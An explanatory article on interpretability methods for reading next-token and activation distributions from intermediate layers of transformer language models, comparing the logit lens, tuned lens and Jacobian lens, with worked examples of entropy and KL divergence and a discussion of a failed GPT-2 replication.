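# Tracing Task-Relevant Distributions Through the Layers of a Language Model

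## Two kinds of distribution inside a language model

A language model takes in text and assigns a probability to every word, or piece of a word, that might come next. Most current models are transformers, a type of neural network introduced in 2017. A transformer represents the text as long lists of numbers, passes them through a stack of layers, often several dozen, and converts only the last layer's output into probabilities. Interpretability researchers, who study what such networks compute, want to know what happens in the earlier layers.

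A distribution describes an intermediate layer more fully than the single word that looks most likely there, which is quick to report but leaves out almost everything else. The word "distribution" has two meanings in this literature. One is the set of probabilities that a model gives to possible next words. The other is the spread of internal vectors that a model produces across many inputs. Both change from layer to layer, and papers sometimes discuss them side by side.

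### From a prompt to a hidden state

Given the prompt "The capital of France is", a language model first splits it into tokens, the words or pieces of words that it reads and predicts. This prompt would have about five. Tokens come from a fixed vocabulary, which has 50,257 entries in GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019. The model then looks up a vector for each token in an embedding matrix and adds information about the token's position in the prompt. In the largest version of GPT-2, each vector has 1,600 numbers, according to the post *interpreting GPT*, and 48 layers then modify these vectors.

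From then on every position in the prompt has its own vector. The vector that the model holds at one position after a given layer is a hidden state, or activation. Each layer has two parts, an attention sub-layer and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which is a small feed-forward network. Both change the hidden state by addition. With h(ℓ) for the hidden state after layer ℓ, Lombardo, Trimigno and Cagnoni (2026), in *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models*, write the update in a form equivalent to

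h(ℓ) = h(ℓ − 1) + a(ℓ) + m(ℓ),

where a(ℓ) is the output of attention and m(ℓ) the output of the MLP. The last hidden state is therefore the original embedding plus everything that all the layers added. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running sum the residual stream. They point out that whatever a layer writes into the sum stays there unless a later layer removes it. This is also why it makes sense to compare layers: successive hidden states at one position have the same size, and they differ only by the outputs of the layers between them.

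Attention moves information between positions. An attention sub-layer consists of several heads that work in parallel, and each head computes a query, a key and a value vector at every position. In a decoder-only transformer, the design behind GPT-2 and most later chat models, a head updates position t by comparing the query at t with the keys at t and earlier positions only. It turns the match scores into weights w(t, i) that sum to one, then takes the weighted average of the values, Σ w(t, i) v(i). A final matrix converts this average into the vector that the head adds to the stream. A head at "is" that puts most of its weight on "France" copies something about France into the last position.

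The MLP works on one position at a time, so it cannot move information between tokens. It projects the hidden state into a larger space, applies a non-linear function and projects the result back. MLPs hold the vast majority of a transformer's parameters, as *An introduction to graphical tensor notation for mechanistic interpretability* (2024) notes.

The last hidden state therefore gets all its information about earlier tokens through attention. In *Sightline*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) prove that if the vector at position s changes slightly, the output of a head at a later position t changes by an amount that has the attention weight w(t, s) as a factor, so a head with zero weight on s passes on no first-order change. Elhage and colleagues' "zero-layer" transformer, which has no attention, embeds a token and converts it straight back into scores, so at best it can learn which tokens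 tend to follow which. It would make the same prediction after "The capital of France is" as after "The capital of Italy is". Adding MLPs would not help, since each would still receive only the vector for "is".

Some recent models don't fit this description. Xu and colleagues note that hybrid models replace some of the attention layers with state-space layers, a recurrent mechanism that also moves information across positions. Other models change the sum itself. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes two large open models whose residual stream consists of several parallel vectors. Each layer takes a weighted mix of these vectors as its input, and the model remixes them before adding the layer's output. *Depth Memory* (2026) describes a scheme called Attention Residuals, in which each layer's input is a weighted sum of the embedding and earlier layers' outputs. The model computes the weights, whereas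 the ordinary design weights them all equally. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) describes a model that uses a less resource-intensive version, with the layers grouped into blocks. In such models, "the hidden state after layer 12" could mean more than one thing, so a researcher has to specify which vector to trace. What follows assumes the ordinary single stream.

### From a hidden state to a next-token distribution

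After the last layer the model normalises the hidden state, which brings it to a standard size. The unembedding matrix W then turns the normalised vector into one score per vocabulary token, the token's logit. Finally the softmax function turns the logits z into probabilities:

p(v) = exp(z(v)) / Σ exp(z(u)),

where the sum runs over all tokens u. In one line, p = softmax(W · norm(h(L))), with L the number of layers. The result is the next-token distribution. For GPT-2 it is a list of 50,257 positive numbers that add up to one. Every position has its own: the hidden state at "France" yields probabilities for what follows "The capital of France". To continue the text, the model needs only the distribution at the last position.

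Softmax depends only on the differences between logits. The ratio of two probabilities, p(u)/p(v), equals exp(z(u) − z(v)), so adding the same number to every logit changes nothing. Multiplying every logit by a number greater than one stretches the differences and makes the distribution sharper. Haim and McNamee (2026), in *Emergent Causal–Geometric Dynamics Across Depth in Large Language Models*, suggest that the length of the final hidden state acts as this multiplier, while its direction determines which tokens score higher than others. However, the formula they use leaves out the final normalisation. RMSNorm, the common variant, divides a vector by its root-mean-square size, so doubling the hidden state before this step leaves the logits practically unchanged. Any sharpening by length has to come from the vector after normalisation.

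Hidden states have the same size at every layer, so the model's final normalisation, unembedding and softmax can also be applied to an earlier one. This method is called the logit lens. More generally, a lens is any fixed rule for computing vocabulary scores from an intermediate hidden state. Applying a lens at each layer gives a sequence of next-token distributions for one position, called its prediction trajectory.

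### Three cities and two measures

An answer distribution is a next-token distribution restricted to a set of possible answers and rescaled to sum to one. For example, a lens might give the following answer distributions over three possible answers after "The capital of France is", at an early layer and at the final layer. The numbers are made up.

| | Early layer | Final layer |
|---|---|---|
| Paris | 0.40 | 0.90 |
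| London | 0.35 | 0.06 |
| Rome | 0.25 | 0.04 |
| Entropy (nats) | 1.08 | 0.39 |

Paris ranks first, London second and Rome third at both layers, so even a full ranking doesn't show how the distribution changes. The three cities have nearly equal probabilities at the early layer, but by the final layer most of the probability is on Paris.

Entropy puts a number on that difference. It is

H(p) = −Σ p(v) ln p(v),

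and with the natural logarithm its unit is the nat. The quantity −ln p(v) is the surprisal of token v, large for improbable tokens, and entropy is the surprisal to expect on average if tokens really do turn up with the probabilities p. It is zero when one token has all the probability. It reaches its maximum, the logarithm of the number of options, when all are equally likely. For three cities the maximum is ln 3, or 1.10 nats, and the early layer sits just below it at 1.08. By the final layer entropy has dropped to 0.39. Taking the exponential makes these figures easier to picture: the early layer is about as undecided as a choice among 2.9 equally likely cities, the final layer as a choice among 1.5.

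Entropy has a blind spot, because it depends on how concentrated the probabilities are and not on which token has them. Had the final layer given Rome 0.90 and Paris 0.04, its entropy would still be 0.39 nats. To compare two distributions token by token, researchers use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

KL(p ‖ q) = Σ p(v) ln(p(v) / q(v)).

This is the extra surprisal, on average, for someone who expects q when the tokens in fact follow p. It is zero only when the two distributions are identical. With the final layer as p and the early layer as q, the calculation is

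0.90 ln(0.90/0.40) + 0.06 ln(0.06/0.35) + 0.04 ln(0.04/0.25) = 0.73 − 0.11 − 0.07 = 0.55 nats.

For the imaginary final layer that settles on Rome, the KL divergence from the same early layer is 0.95 nats. The KL divergence therefore differs between two outcomes that have the same entropy.

KL divergence depends on the order of its two arguments, so it is not a distance in the everyday sense. With the early layer as p and the final layer as q, the same three cities give 0.75 nats. *interpreting GPT*, the post that introduced the logit lens, first described GPT-2's predictions as jumping away from the input at the first layer and then moving smoothly towards the output. A reader objected that KL divergence does not measure lengths along a path. An addendum to the post accepts the objection and adds a second comparison, against the input.

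In the cities example, the intermediate layers mainly raised Paris relative to both London and Rome. Paris's logit lead over London grew from 0.13 to 2.71, while the odds of London against Rome barely changed, from 1.4 to 1.5. Multiplying all the early logits by the same factor could not have done this, because a factor large enough to put Paris that far ahead of London would have made Rome's probability almost zero.

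### A cloud of hidden states

The first kind of distribution comes from a single prompt, with one hidden state at each layer, but the second kind requires many prompts. If we feed the model several hundred questions about capital cities and record the hidden state at the last token of each after layer 12, we get several hundred points in a space with as many dimensions as the hidden state has numbers. This cloud of points is an activation distribution. *The Intrinsic Dimension of Prompts in Internal Representations of Large Language Models* (Viswanathan, Gardinazzi and colleagues, 2025) uses its standard mathematical form, the empirical measure, which gives each of the n recorded points a weight of 1/n.

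A next-token distribution assigns probabilities to tokens, and a single hidden state determines it completely. An activation distribution is a sample in which each prompt contributes one point, and the weights on those points reflect the researcher's choice of inputs, not the model's confidence. Its natural description is geometric: where its centre lies, in which directions it spreads, and whether it falls into clusters or occupies a distinct region. "Task-relevant distribution" covers both an answer distribution and the activation distribution of a task's inputs, and a claim about one need not hold for the other.

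A cloud also depends on which hidden states go into it, so *Less is More* (2025) defines a cloud by both the layer and the token positions taken from each text. The choice of tokens can reverse a result. Viswanathan and colleagues formed a separate cloud from all the tokens of each of 2,244 texts, each 1,024 tokens long, and estimated its intrinsic dimension, roughly the number of independent directions in which neighbouring points vary. The dimension peaked in early to middle layers, and shuffling a text's tokens raised the peak. Cheng and colleagues had earlier formed clouds from the last tokens of many different prompts and found that shuffling lowered the dimension. Viswanathan and colleagues attribute the conflict to how the clouds were formed. Tokens within one text share a subject, and their clouds have a dimension of around 10, compared with around 40 for last tokens from unrelated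 prompts, which share much less. An activation distribution, as used here, collects many inputs at one layer and one position, so it corresponds to a cloud of last tokens from many prompts.

A hidden state is involved in both kinds of distribution. It is one point in a cloud, and at the final layer it also determines a complete next-token distribution. Haim and McNamee tested whether nearby points give similar predictions, using three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters and sets of a thousand Wikipedia passages. For every pair of passages in a set, they measured how far apart the hidden states were at each layer, and used a symmetric version of the KL divergence to measure how far apart the model's final next-token distributions were. At the full stop that ended every passage, the two measurements agreed increasingly with depth. At a token near the end that varied between passages, the angle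 between hidden states began to track the difference in predictions only in the later layers, and straight-line distance never did so reliably.

The final normalisation partly explains this. Two hidden states at the last layer that point the same way but differ in length yield almost the same next-token distribution, even if they are far apart in the cloud. At earlier layers, a difference between hidden states can also grow or disappear as later layers process it. A visible gap between two clouds may therefore have no effect on what the model predicts.

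Two questions therefore need separate answers. The first is how next-token distributions and activation distributions change from layer to layer. The second is whether a change in either one, or a difference in either one between two sets of inputs, corresponds to anything in the meaning of the text, and whether the model's output depends on it.

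## Reading a next-token distribution from an intermediate layer

Training fits the unembedding to hidden states from the last layer, and those from an intermediate layer may look quite different. Researchers have proposed three main ways to handle this mismatch. nostalgebraist introduced the logit lens in *interpreting GPT* (2020) and applied no correction. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues trained a correction for each layer in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023). In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), a paper from Anthropic, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues computed each layer's correction from derivatives instead.

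One formula covers all three. For a hidden state h(ℓ), the lens returns the distribution

q(ℓ) = softmax(W · norm(M(ℓ) h(ℓ) + b(ℓ))),

where W and norm are the model's own unembedding and final normalisation, M(ℓ) is a square matrix and b(ℓ) is a constant vector. The lenses differ only in M and b.

| Lens | M(ℓ) | b(ℓ) | Where the values come from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit lens | Identity matrix | Zero | No fitting |
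| Tuned lens | Matrix A(ℓ) | Vector b(ℓ) | Training to match the final distribution |
| Jacobian lens | Matrix J(ℓ) | Zero | Derivatives of later outputs, averaged over many texts |

### The logit lens

The final hidden state is h(ℓ) plus whatever the later layers add, and Belrose and colleagues describe the logit lens as setting that second part to zero, which leaves

q(ℓ) = softmax(W · norm(h(ℓ))).

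Reading a next-token distribution from an intermediate layer takes one matrix multiplication per hidden state. The method assumes that what later layers add does not matter much on average. It also assumes, as *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) points out, that layer ℓ already stores a concept along the direction it will have at the output.

The architecture doesn't guarantee the second assumption. nostalgebraist imagines a model that performs the same computation as GPT-2 but rotates the hidden state at every layer. It would lose no information and make the same predictions, but multiplying its intermediate states by the unembedding would produce nonsense. *interpreting GPT* gives two reasons why training tends not to produce such a model. First, a layer that adds to its input leaves the existing directions in place unless it learns to do otherwise. Second, weight decay, a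 training penalty on the sum of squared weights, favours many small changes over one large change. For example, a change of size 1 in a single layer adds 1 to the penalty, while ten changes of size 0.1 add 0.1 in total.

The lens gives sensible results on GPT-2. The earliest layers sometimes yield nonsense and sometimes words of the right part of speech, and the guesses improve in later layers. The early guesses for the word after "GPT-3, an" in the abstract of the GPT-3 paper include "enormous" and "massive". After "an aut", the guess is "oreceptor" before it changes to "oregressive", the correct continuation.

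The logit lens does less well on a text whose first sentence gives one meaning of "plasma" and whose second sentence starts similarly but stops just before repeating the word. GPT-2 correctly predicts "plasma", but the word reaches the top of the lens's ranking only in the very last layers. The model must have kept enough information about the first "plasma" to copy it, but in a form or at a position where the lens did not pick it up. nostalgebraist warns that hidden states probably contain much that scores over tokens cannot express. So a word's presence near the top of a logit lens readout is some evidence that the layer represents it, but its absence is very weak evidence that the layer does not.

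The lens works much less well on other models. nostalgebraist found in 2021 that it extracted little from GPT-Neo, an open model family, and tried a variant that keeps the last transformer layer and skips only those before it. The variant helped in part. On the 2.7-billion-parameter GPT-Neo, according to Belrose and colleagues, the logit lens still gave no interpretable predictions before layer 21. On the multilingual model BLOOM and on OPT 125M, a small model from Meta, they found something stranger. In more than half the layers the top token was often the input token, the word the model had just read, which almost never happens with GPT-2. The same readout can therefore mean different things in different models. (*Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* describes this as the lens failing entirely on BLOOM and OPT, which is a stronger claim than the 2023 paper makes.)

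The readouts are systematically biased even where they look sensible. To measure this bias, Belrose and colleagues separately averaged the lens's distributions and the model's final distributions over a large sample of text, then computed the KL divergence between the two averages. An unbiased lens would give every token the same average probability as the final layer does, even if it were wrong about individual positions. For most layers of GPT-Neo-2.7B, the divergence was around 4 to 5 bits, or about 3 nats. By the same measure, the final outputs of Pythia 160M and Pythia 12B differ by only 0.0068 bits, although the larger model has 75 times as many parameters.

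A bias of that size makes prediction trajectories hard to interpret. If the lens gives a word too little probability at every intermediate layer, that word will appear to gain support with depth on almost any prompt, whatever the model is doing. Belrose and colleagues argue that an observer should not be able to predict which way a rational forecaster's beliefs will move, but anyone who knew the direction of the logit lens's bias could bet against it and expect to profit. So the lens's trajectory cannot record a belief that responds to new evidence.

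### Representational drift and the tuned lens

The logit lens can mislead partly because a model may represent the same feature differently at different layers, which Belrose and colleagues call representational drift. Suppose hidden states had only two numbers, and the unembedding scored Paris by the first and London by the second. If layer 10 holds its evidence for Paris in the second number, and a later layer moves it to the first, the logit lens at layer 10 will rank London above Paris.

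The evidence for drift comes from covariance matrices, which record how much each dimension of the hidden state varies across inputs and which dimensions vary together. In Pythia 12B, two outlier dimensions appear at layer 4 and dominate the covariance from then on. With these removed, the covariance matrices of two layers become gradually less similar as the layers get further apart. The covariance at the final layer often differs sharply from that of the layers just before it, which is a problem for the logit lens because it reads earlier hidden states in the final layer's coordinates.

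The change in covariance between two layers predicts how well a correction fitted at one works at the other. When Belrose and colleagues applied each layer's correction to every other layer, the loss in accuracy was small for neighbouring layers and grew as covariance similarity fell (rank correlation −0.78). However, a change in covariance does not prove that any particular concept has moved, because a layer could add new variation without changing the existing directions.

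The tuned lens builds up this correction in two steps. The first replaces the zero in the logit lens with a constant vector b(ℓ), which can stand in for whatever the later layers add on average. The second multiplies the hidden state by a matrix A(ℓ), which can rotate, stretch or mix its dimensions. The result is

q(ℓ) = softmax(W · norm(A(ℓ) h(ℓ) + b(ℓ))).

In the two-number example, a matrix that swaps the two numbers would make Paris the top prediction again. Belrose and colleagues call the pair A(ℓ), b(ℓ) a translator. They freeze the language model and train each translator to minimise the average KL(p ‖ q(ℓ)), where p is the model's own final distribution. Training starts from the identity matrix, which is in effect the logit lens. It takes 250 steps of about 262,000 tokens each, or about 66 million tokens in total. Reusing the model's unembedding keeps the lens fairly small. In GPT-2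 small, whose hidden states have 768 numbers, each matrix has about 590,000 entries, while a separate unembedding would need nearly 39 million per layer.

The 2023 tests used models of up to 20 billion parameters. The tuned lens had much lower bias than the logit lens on GPT-Neo-2.7B. Its perplexity, the exponential of the average surprisal of the tokens that actually come next, was lower at every depth in the Pythia models and GPT-NeoX-20B, and varied less between separately trained models. On BLOOM 560M, the tuned lens also did better, whether or not both lenses kept the last transformer layer.

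A well-trained tuned lens should do at least as well as the logit lens on text similar to its training data, because the logit lens is one setting of the tuned lens and training searches for the setting that best matches the final distribution. It was less obvious that a single affine map (a matrix and a constant) could approximate many layers as well as it did on text the translators had not seen in training. Belrose and colleagues also applied a lens trained on LLaMA 13B to Vicuna 13B, a chat model fine-tuned from it. At worst, the divergence from Vicuna's output was 0.3 bits per byte higher than with a lens trained on Vicuna itself, and on a set of chat conversations they found no significant difference. They also used tuned-lens trajectories to detect malicious prompts. More recently, *Interpreting Language Model Hidden States at Scale* (2026) describes similar translators for a Llama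 model with 70 billion parameters and 80 layers.

### Prediction or computation?

The main objection to the tuned lens is that its trained map may show what can be predicted from a hidden state rather than what the model has computed by that layer. For example, a layer might represent "France" and "capital city" before the model has looked up the answer. In the training text, states containing "France" often precede French words and places, and states containing "capital city" often precede the names of capitals. A linear map can learn to raise the probability of both groups of tokens. Paris belongs to both, so the lens would then show Paris before the model has retrieved it.

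Belrose and colleagues address an older version of this worry, about probes, which are small classifiers that researchers train to detect properties such as parts of speech in hidden states. A probe trained on human labels can learn the task itself, so its output may contain information the model never extracted. They reply that the tuned lens is trained to match the model's own final distribution, not human labels, so training doesn't push it to learn anything beyond what the model has learned. They also intervened on hidden states and found that the directions that most influence the lens's output tend to have a disproportionate influence on the model's output too.

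The reply is a better answer to the older worry than to the France example. The later layers' computations are part of what the model has learned, and a translator at layer 10 can lower its training loss by anticipating them. Interventions don't rule out this problem either. If the model later uses "France" to find Paris, disturbing the France direction will change both the model's output and the lens's readout, even though the lens showed the answer before the model had computed it.

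Gurnee and colleagues report what looks like this kind of anticipation in Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model. One of their two-step reasoning prompts requires identifying Mars to reach the answer, "red". Their own lens showed "color", then "Mars", then "red" at successive depths. The tuned lens showed "red" from layer 38 onwards, with layers numbered from 0 to 100 by depth. "Mars" appeared lower in some of its readouts, but the output prediction displaced it. On prompts where the next token was only punctuation or a line break, the tuned lens recovered almost none of the intermediate concepts that the model needed.

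Gurnee and colleagues also examined the components of a trained tuned lens. In the first third of the model, its matrix was close to the identity, and removing the constant b(ℓ) made its distributions almost the same as the logit lens's. The tuned lens's better predictions at these depths therefore came from a vector that is the same for every prompt. Their conclusion that the tuned lens ignores the input there goes slightly too far, because the hidden state still enters the formula. Even so, the early part of a tuned-lens trajectory may reflect little more than which tokens are common.

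This evidence comes from a paper that introduces a competing lens, and from one model whose weights are not public. The mechanism is plausible enough that it probably occurs in other models too. The tuned lens is still the right tool for estimating how much of the final distribution is linearly recoverable from layer 20, since it is meant to anticipate the output. But it can give the wrong order when used to determine whether the model identified Mars before it selected red.

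### The Jacobian lens

Gurnee and colleagues wanted a lens that shows the concepts a model is in a position to put into words, now or later in the text, even if it never does. Their Jacobian lens, or J-lens, measures the average effect of a small change in a hidden state on the model's outputs.

A Jacobian is a matrix of derivatives. Here, its entry in row i and column j says how much the i-th number of a final hidden state changes per unit of change in the j-th number of an earlier one. Write h(ℓ, t) for the hidden state at layer ℓ and position t. A change there can affect the final hidden state at t and, through attention, at every later position t′. The lens averages all these effects:

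J(ℓ) = average of ∂h(L, t′)/∂h(ℓ, t) over prompts, positions t and positions t′ ≥ t.

The readout is then softmax(W · norm(J(ℓ) h(ℓ))). The derivative for a single prompt mixes the model's general disposition to say a word with how the concept is used in that prompt. The averaging is meant to separate the two.

A researcher runs the model on ordinary text and computes the derivatives by backpropagation, without a loss function or any training. This takes one backward pass for each dimension of the hidden state. The standard version uses a thousand sequences of 128 tokens, but in Gurnee and colleagues' tests, ten sequences were enough to outperform both older lenses at recovering intermediate concepts. For Sonnet 4.5, they stop one layer before the end because including the last layer sometimes added noise.

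Including later positions makes a large difference to what the lens measures. A sequence of 128 tokens contains 8,256 pairs of positions with t′ ≥ t, and the two positions are the same in only 128 of them. Neel Nanda, who leads a language model interpretability team at Google DeepMind, explains why including later positions helps in his contribution to *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a set of invited reviews by Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues. When a model reads "Michael Jordan", it retrieves "basketball" at the token "Jordan", even though the text may never mention the sport. "Basketball" is unlikely to be the next word but likely to appear a little later. *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* (2026) cites earlier evidence that one hidden state can carry information about tokens several positions ahead, which a lens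 aimed only at the next token is unlikely to show.

In *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts*, Yan, Ding and colleagues (2026) measured the size of the Jacobian for each pair of positions in the average and found that a small fraction of pairs accounts for most of the total. Many of these pairs are close together in the text, while others involve a few positions that affect, or respond to, many others. The lens recovered intermediate concepts better when they built it from only the 10 to 20 per cent of positions with the largest Jacobians.

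The J-lens output is a softmax, so it sums to one, but it does not estimate the next-token distribution. Its matrix mixes effects on the current position with effects on many later ones. The J-lens also omits the constant term that a linear approximation to the later layers would normally include to account for what they add regardless of the input. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, likewise distinguishes the logit lens and tuned lens, which estimate the next token, from the J-lens, which describes how a hidden state influences outputs. Gurnee and colleagues mostly use the ranking of tokens and pay little attention to the probabilities, which seems right. Entropy calculated from a J-lens readout would not measure the model's uncertainty about the next token.

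To compare the three lenses, Gurnee and colleagues assembled six sets of prompts in which the model has to infer a known concept that appears neither in the prompt nor in the predicted output. They then checked how high each lens ranked that concept at any layer. The J-lens came first on all six sets, and the tuned lens came last. The J-lens's lead over the logit lens was modest for two-step factual questions and word associations, and substantial for multilingual prompts, arithmetic, poetry and misspelled words. When they measured agreement with the model's own next-token distribution instead, the order reversed. The tuned lens was best at every depth, and the J-lens had the highest KL divergence through most of the network. They call this weaker agreement a feature of the method. In their experiments, swapping one concept for another along J-lens directions changed the model's answers more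 often than swapping along the other lenses' directions.

The J-lens paper presents its method as a correction for representational drift. Nanda suggests that correcting drift may explain the smaller part of the method's advantage over the logit lens. In the paper's comparisons, a J-lens restricted to effects on the same position only mildly outperforms the logit lens, so most of the measured advantage seems to come from including effects on future tokens. He adds that the authors say the restricted version still gives visibly better readouts in earlier layers, an improvement their scores may not capture.

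The lens has one direction per vocabulary token, so it shows only a fragment of a concept that takes several tokens, such as "black" for "blackmail". The lens's readouts are mostly noise in roughly the first third of the model, and Gurnee and colleagues could not make sense of the top tokens at some deeper positions.

### How different are derivatives from training?

Gurnee and colleagues call the tuned lens correlational and their own lens causal. A made-up example shows how the two could differ. Let x be a model's internal evidence for France, equal to 0 in half of all prompts and 1 in the other half. Suppose x passes straight through to the output, where it raises the score of "France", and later layers add 1 to the score of "Paris" whenever x is above 0.5.

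Linear regression, which fits the best straight line, would give the Paris score a slope of 1 per unit of x, so a trained lens would display both France and Paris. But the derivative of the Paris score is zero at x = 0 and at x = 1, because a tiny change from either value does not move x across the threshold. A lens built from derivatives therefore displays only France, which is what the layer represents. Nanda gives a similar explanation for why the J-lens outperforms the tuned lens. An infinitesimal change is too small to trigger further processing, so the readout shows what the layer already represents and omits what the model would later infer from it.

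This depends on how x is distributed. If x instead follows a normal distribution with the same mean and variance, and a very steep slope replaces the threshold, some prompts fall on the slope, where a tiny change in x has a large effect. The regression coefficient and the average derivative are then both 0.80.

Yan and colleagues show that this holds in general. If hidden states h follow a Gaussian distribution and the output y is a smooth function of h, then

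average Jacobian = Cov(y, h) Cov(h)⁻¹,

and the right-hand side is the matrix that least-squares regression would find. The result goes back to an identity that the statistician Charles Stein published in 1981. Under those conditions the J-lens matrix would be the one that regression gives for predicting the average of present and future final states, and the word "causal" would mark no difference in the numbers.

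Real hidden states depart from the conditions in two ways. First, they are not Gaussian. In the same set of reviews, Dehaene and colleagues remark on how "spiky" the activations along J-lens directions are, which makes them more like the two-valued x than the Gaussian one. Second, the output at a later position depends on the hidden states at many positions, which are correlated with one another. The derivative holds the other positions fixed, while regression on one position lets them vary with it and attributes some of their effect to that position. Yan and colleagues' derivation omits this second difference because it treats the output as a function of a single hidden state. The lenses therefore still differ, but the size of the difference has to be measured for each model and layer.

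Yan and colleagues measured the first departure on Qwen3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model. The errors from replacing the later layers with a linear map and from non-Gaussian hidden states were both smaller in layers closer to the output. The paper's combined figure adds an error in the output to an error in a matrix, so only its trend is very informative. These errors are one explanation for the noisy readouts in early layers. Gurnee and colleagues had left open whether the early layers contain nothing a model could put into words or contain something the lens fails to read. The large errors in those layers make the second possibility more likely but don't rule out the first.

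### A failed replication on GPT-2

A self-described beginner, working independently, compared the J-lens with the logit lens on GPT-2 small (124 million parameters). The J-lens did worse at all 11 intermediate layers. The code appears to have been sound, since it reproduced the logit lens exactly when the identity matrix replaced J(ℓ), and its derivatives matched direct perturbations of the network to within about one part in a million.

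The main metric, computed on 60 held-out prompts, was the rank each lens gave at earlier layers to the model's top output token. The logit lens's median rank stayed between 1 and 43 throughout. The J-lens's median rank was in the thousands at early layers and fell to between about 5 and 38 only in the last two layers checked. A second metric was the log-probability each lens gave at layer 9 to the next five tokens of the text. The J-lens's log-probabilities were about 8 to 9 nats lower than the logit lens's at each of the five positions, which means its probabilities were thousands of times smaller.

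The first metric tests next-token prediction. Gurnee and colleagues had already reported that the J-lens is the worst of the three lenses at this, so a poor score on GPT-2 is consistent with their findings. Still, the experimenter had some reason to expect better. Gurnee and colleagues describe the J-lens as a principled refinement of the logit lens that corrects for changing coordinates, which suggests it should recover the next token at least as well as the logit lens does.

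The second metric is closer to the purpose of the lens, because J(ℓ) averages over later positions. But it scores the probabilities of tokens rather than their ranks. A uniform guess over GPT-2's vocabulary has a surprisal of 10.8 nats. The J-lens did worse than that unless the logit lens predicted words up to five positions ahead with a surprisal of only 2 or 3 nats, which is unlikely for so small a model. A lens can score this badly by putting nearly all its probability on a few wrong tokens, even if the right ones rank fairly high among the rest. Also, most upcoming tokens in ordinary text are common words and punctuation. Neither metric tested whether a lens could find a known, unspoken concept such as Mars, the task on which the J-lens had outperformed its rivals.

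Fitting the lens on 150 sequences instead of 30 made little difference. Leaving the first 16 tokens of each sequence out of the average improved the J-lens's typical rank in early layers from 8,320 to 1,937, and leaving out 32 improved it to 408. The J-lens still lost the comparison at every layer. Gurnee and colleagues had found no meaningful benefit from skipping early tokens on Sonnet 4.5, so a fitting method that works for a large model may give a badly distorted average on GPT-2.

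Keeping only the largest 1 per cent of the entries in J(ℓ) seemed to reverse the result, with the J-lens scoring better at 7 of 11 layers. However, it ranked only nine different tokens first across all 60 prompts, all of them filler such as commas and spaces. Common tokens are often correct, so a lens can score well on rank without extracting any information about the prompt.

On GPT-2 medium (355 million parameters), the J-lens did better at one of 23 layers. A difference between ranks of 220 and 221, in either direction, is well within noise.

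The write-up describes the gap on future tokens as growing with model size, but in its own figures the gap shrinks, from 8–9 nats on the small model to 5–7.3 nats on the medium one. GPT-2 is also a favourable test case for the logit lens, which nostalgebraist developed on GPT-2 models and which fails on several other model families.

Attempts on larger models have gone better. Nanda, Camila Blank and Agam Bhatia built a J-lens for Qwen 3.6 27B from 25 sequences, leaving out the first four tokens of each because their hidden states were unusually large. Like Gurnee and colleagues, they tested it on new prompts with known intermediate concepts. The multilingual and misspelling results replicated, and they counted word association as a success despite low scores because their data allowed only one correct answer. The poetry and arithmetic results did not replicate. They suspect that they made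 mistakes or that the model was too weak for these tasks. The results for two-step factual questions were ambiguous because the concept and the answer, such as France and Paris, may have been too closely related to tell apart.

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) extends the evidence to models not much bigger than GPT-2 medium, covering 19 models with between 410 million and 14 billion parameters. In 18 of them, adding a word's J-lens direction to the hidden states halfway through the network made that word the top choice among 1,500 candidates at least 92 per cent of the time. The exception, Qwen3-8B, reached 98.7 per cent when the direction was added at a later layer. Averaged derivatives therefore capture how small models respond when these directions are added to their hidden states. These results do not show whether the same directions reveal unspoken concepts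 in a model the size of GPT-2, and Gurnee and colleagues say they do not know whether smaller models have such representations at all.

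## Measuring how the prediction changes from layer to layer

Applying a lens to all 48 layers of the largest GPT-2 produces about 2.4 million probabilities for a single position in a text. Researchers reduce these probabilities to a few numbers to compare trajectories. If p is the model's output distribution and q(ℓ) is the lens's distribution at layer ℓ, KL(p ‖ q(ℓ)) measures how much the lens's distribution still differs from the output, and KL(q(ℓ) ‖ q(ℓ − 1)) measures how much it has changed since the previous layer. A third measure is the entropy of q(ℓ). Two more use only the most probable token. Top-1 agreement is the share of positions where the lens's top token already matches the model's. Belrose and colleagues define prediction depth as the number of layers after which the lens's top token stops changing.

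These measures can disagree. Here is a made-up trajectory for "The capital of France is" in a four-layer model, again with only three possible answers.

| | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Layer 4 (output) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris | 0.40 | 0.04 | 0.48 | 0.90 |
| London | 0.35 | 0.06 | 0.49 | 0.06 |
| Rome | 0.25 | 0.90 | 0.03 | 0.04 |
| KL to the final layer (nats) | 0.55 | 2.68 | 0.45 | 0 |
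| KL from the previous layer (nats) | – | 0.95 | 2.12 | 0.45 |
| Entropy (nats) | 1.08 | 0.39 | 0.81 | 0.39 |
| Top token matches the output | Yes | No | No | Yes |

Layer 2 has the same entropy as the output but favours Rome. The biggest change between adjacent layers comes at layer 3, but it mostly undoes the change at layer 2, so a large change doesn't necessarily mean much progress. Layer 3 is closer to the output than layer 1 by KL divergence, even though layer 1 has the right top token and layer 3 doesn't. The prediction depth is 4 because London leads by one percentage point at layer 3. If Paris had led by one point instead, the depth would have been 3, but the KL divergence to the final layer would only have changed from 0.45 to 0.43.

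All five measures also depend on the lens. A tuned lens has a different matrix at each layer, so its readout can change even where a layer leaves the hidden state unchanged. The choice of lens can also reverse the sign of a correlation. Belrose and colleagues tested whether prediction depth reflects a question's difficulty, in which case questions that the model learned late should also take more layers to answer. For each question, they used 143 training checkpoints of Pythia 12B to find the training step after which the model's answer stopped changing. With the tuned lens, the rank correlation between this step and prediction depth was positive on all 11 tasks in their results, ranging from 0.16 to 0.66. With the logit lens, it was negative on two of them (−0.10 and −0.34) for the same model and questions.

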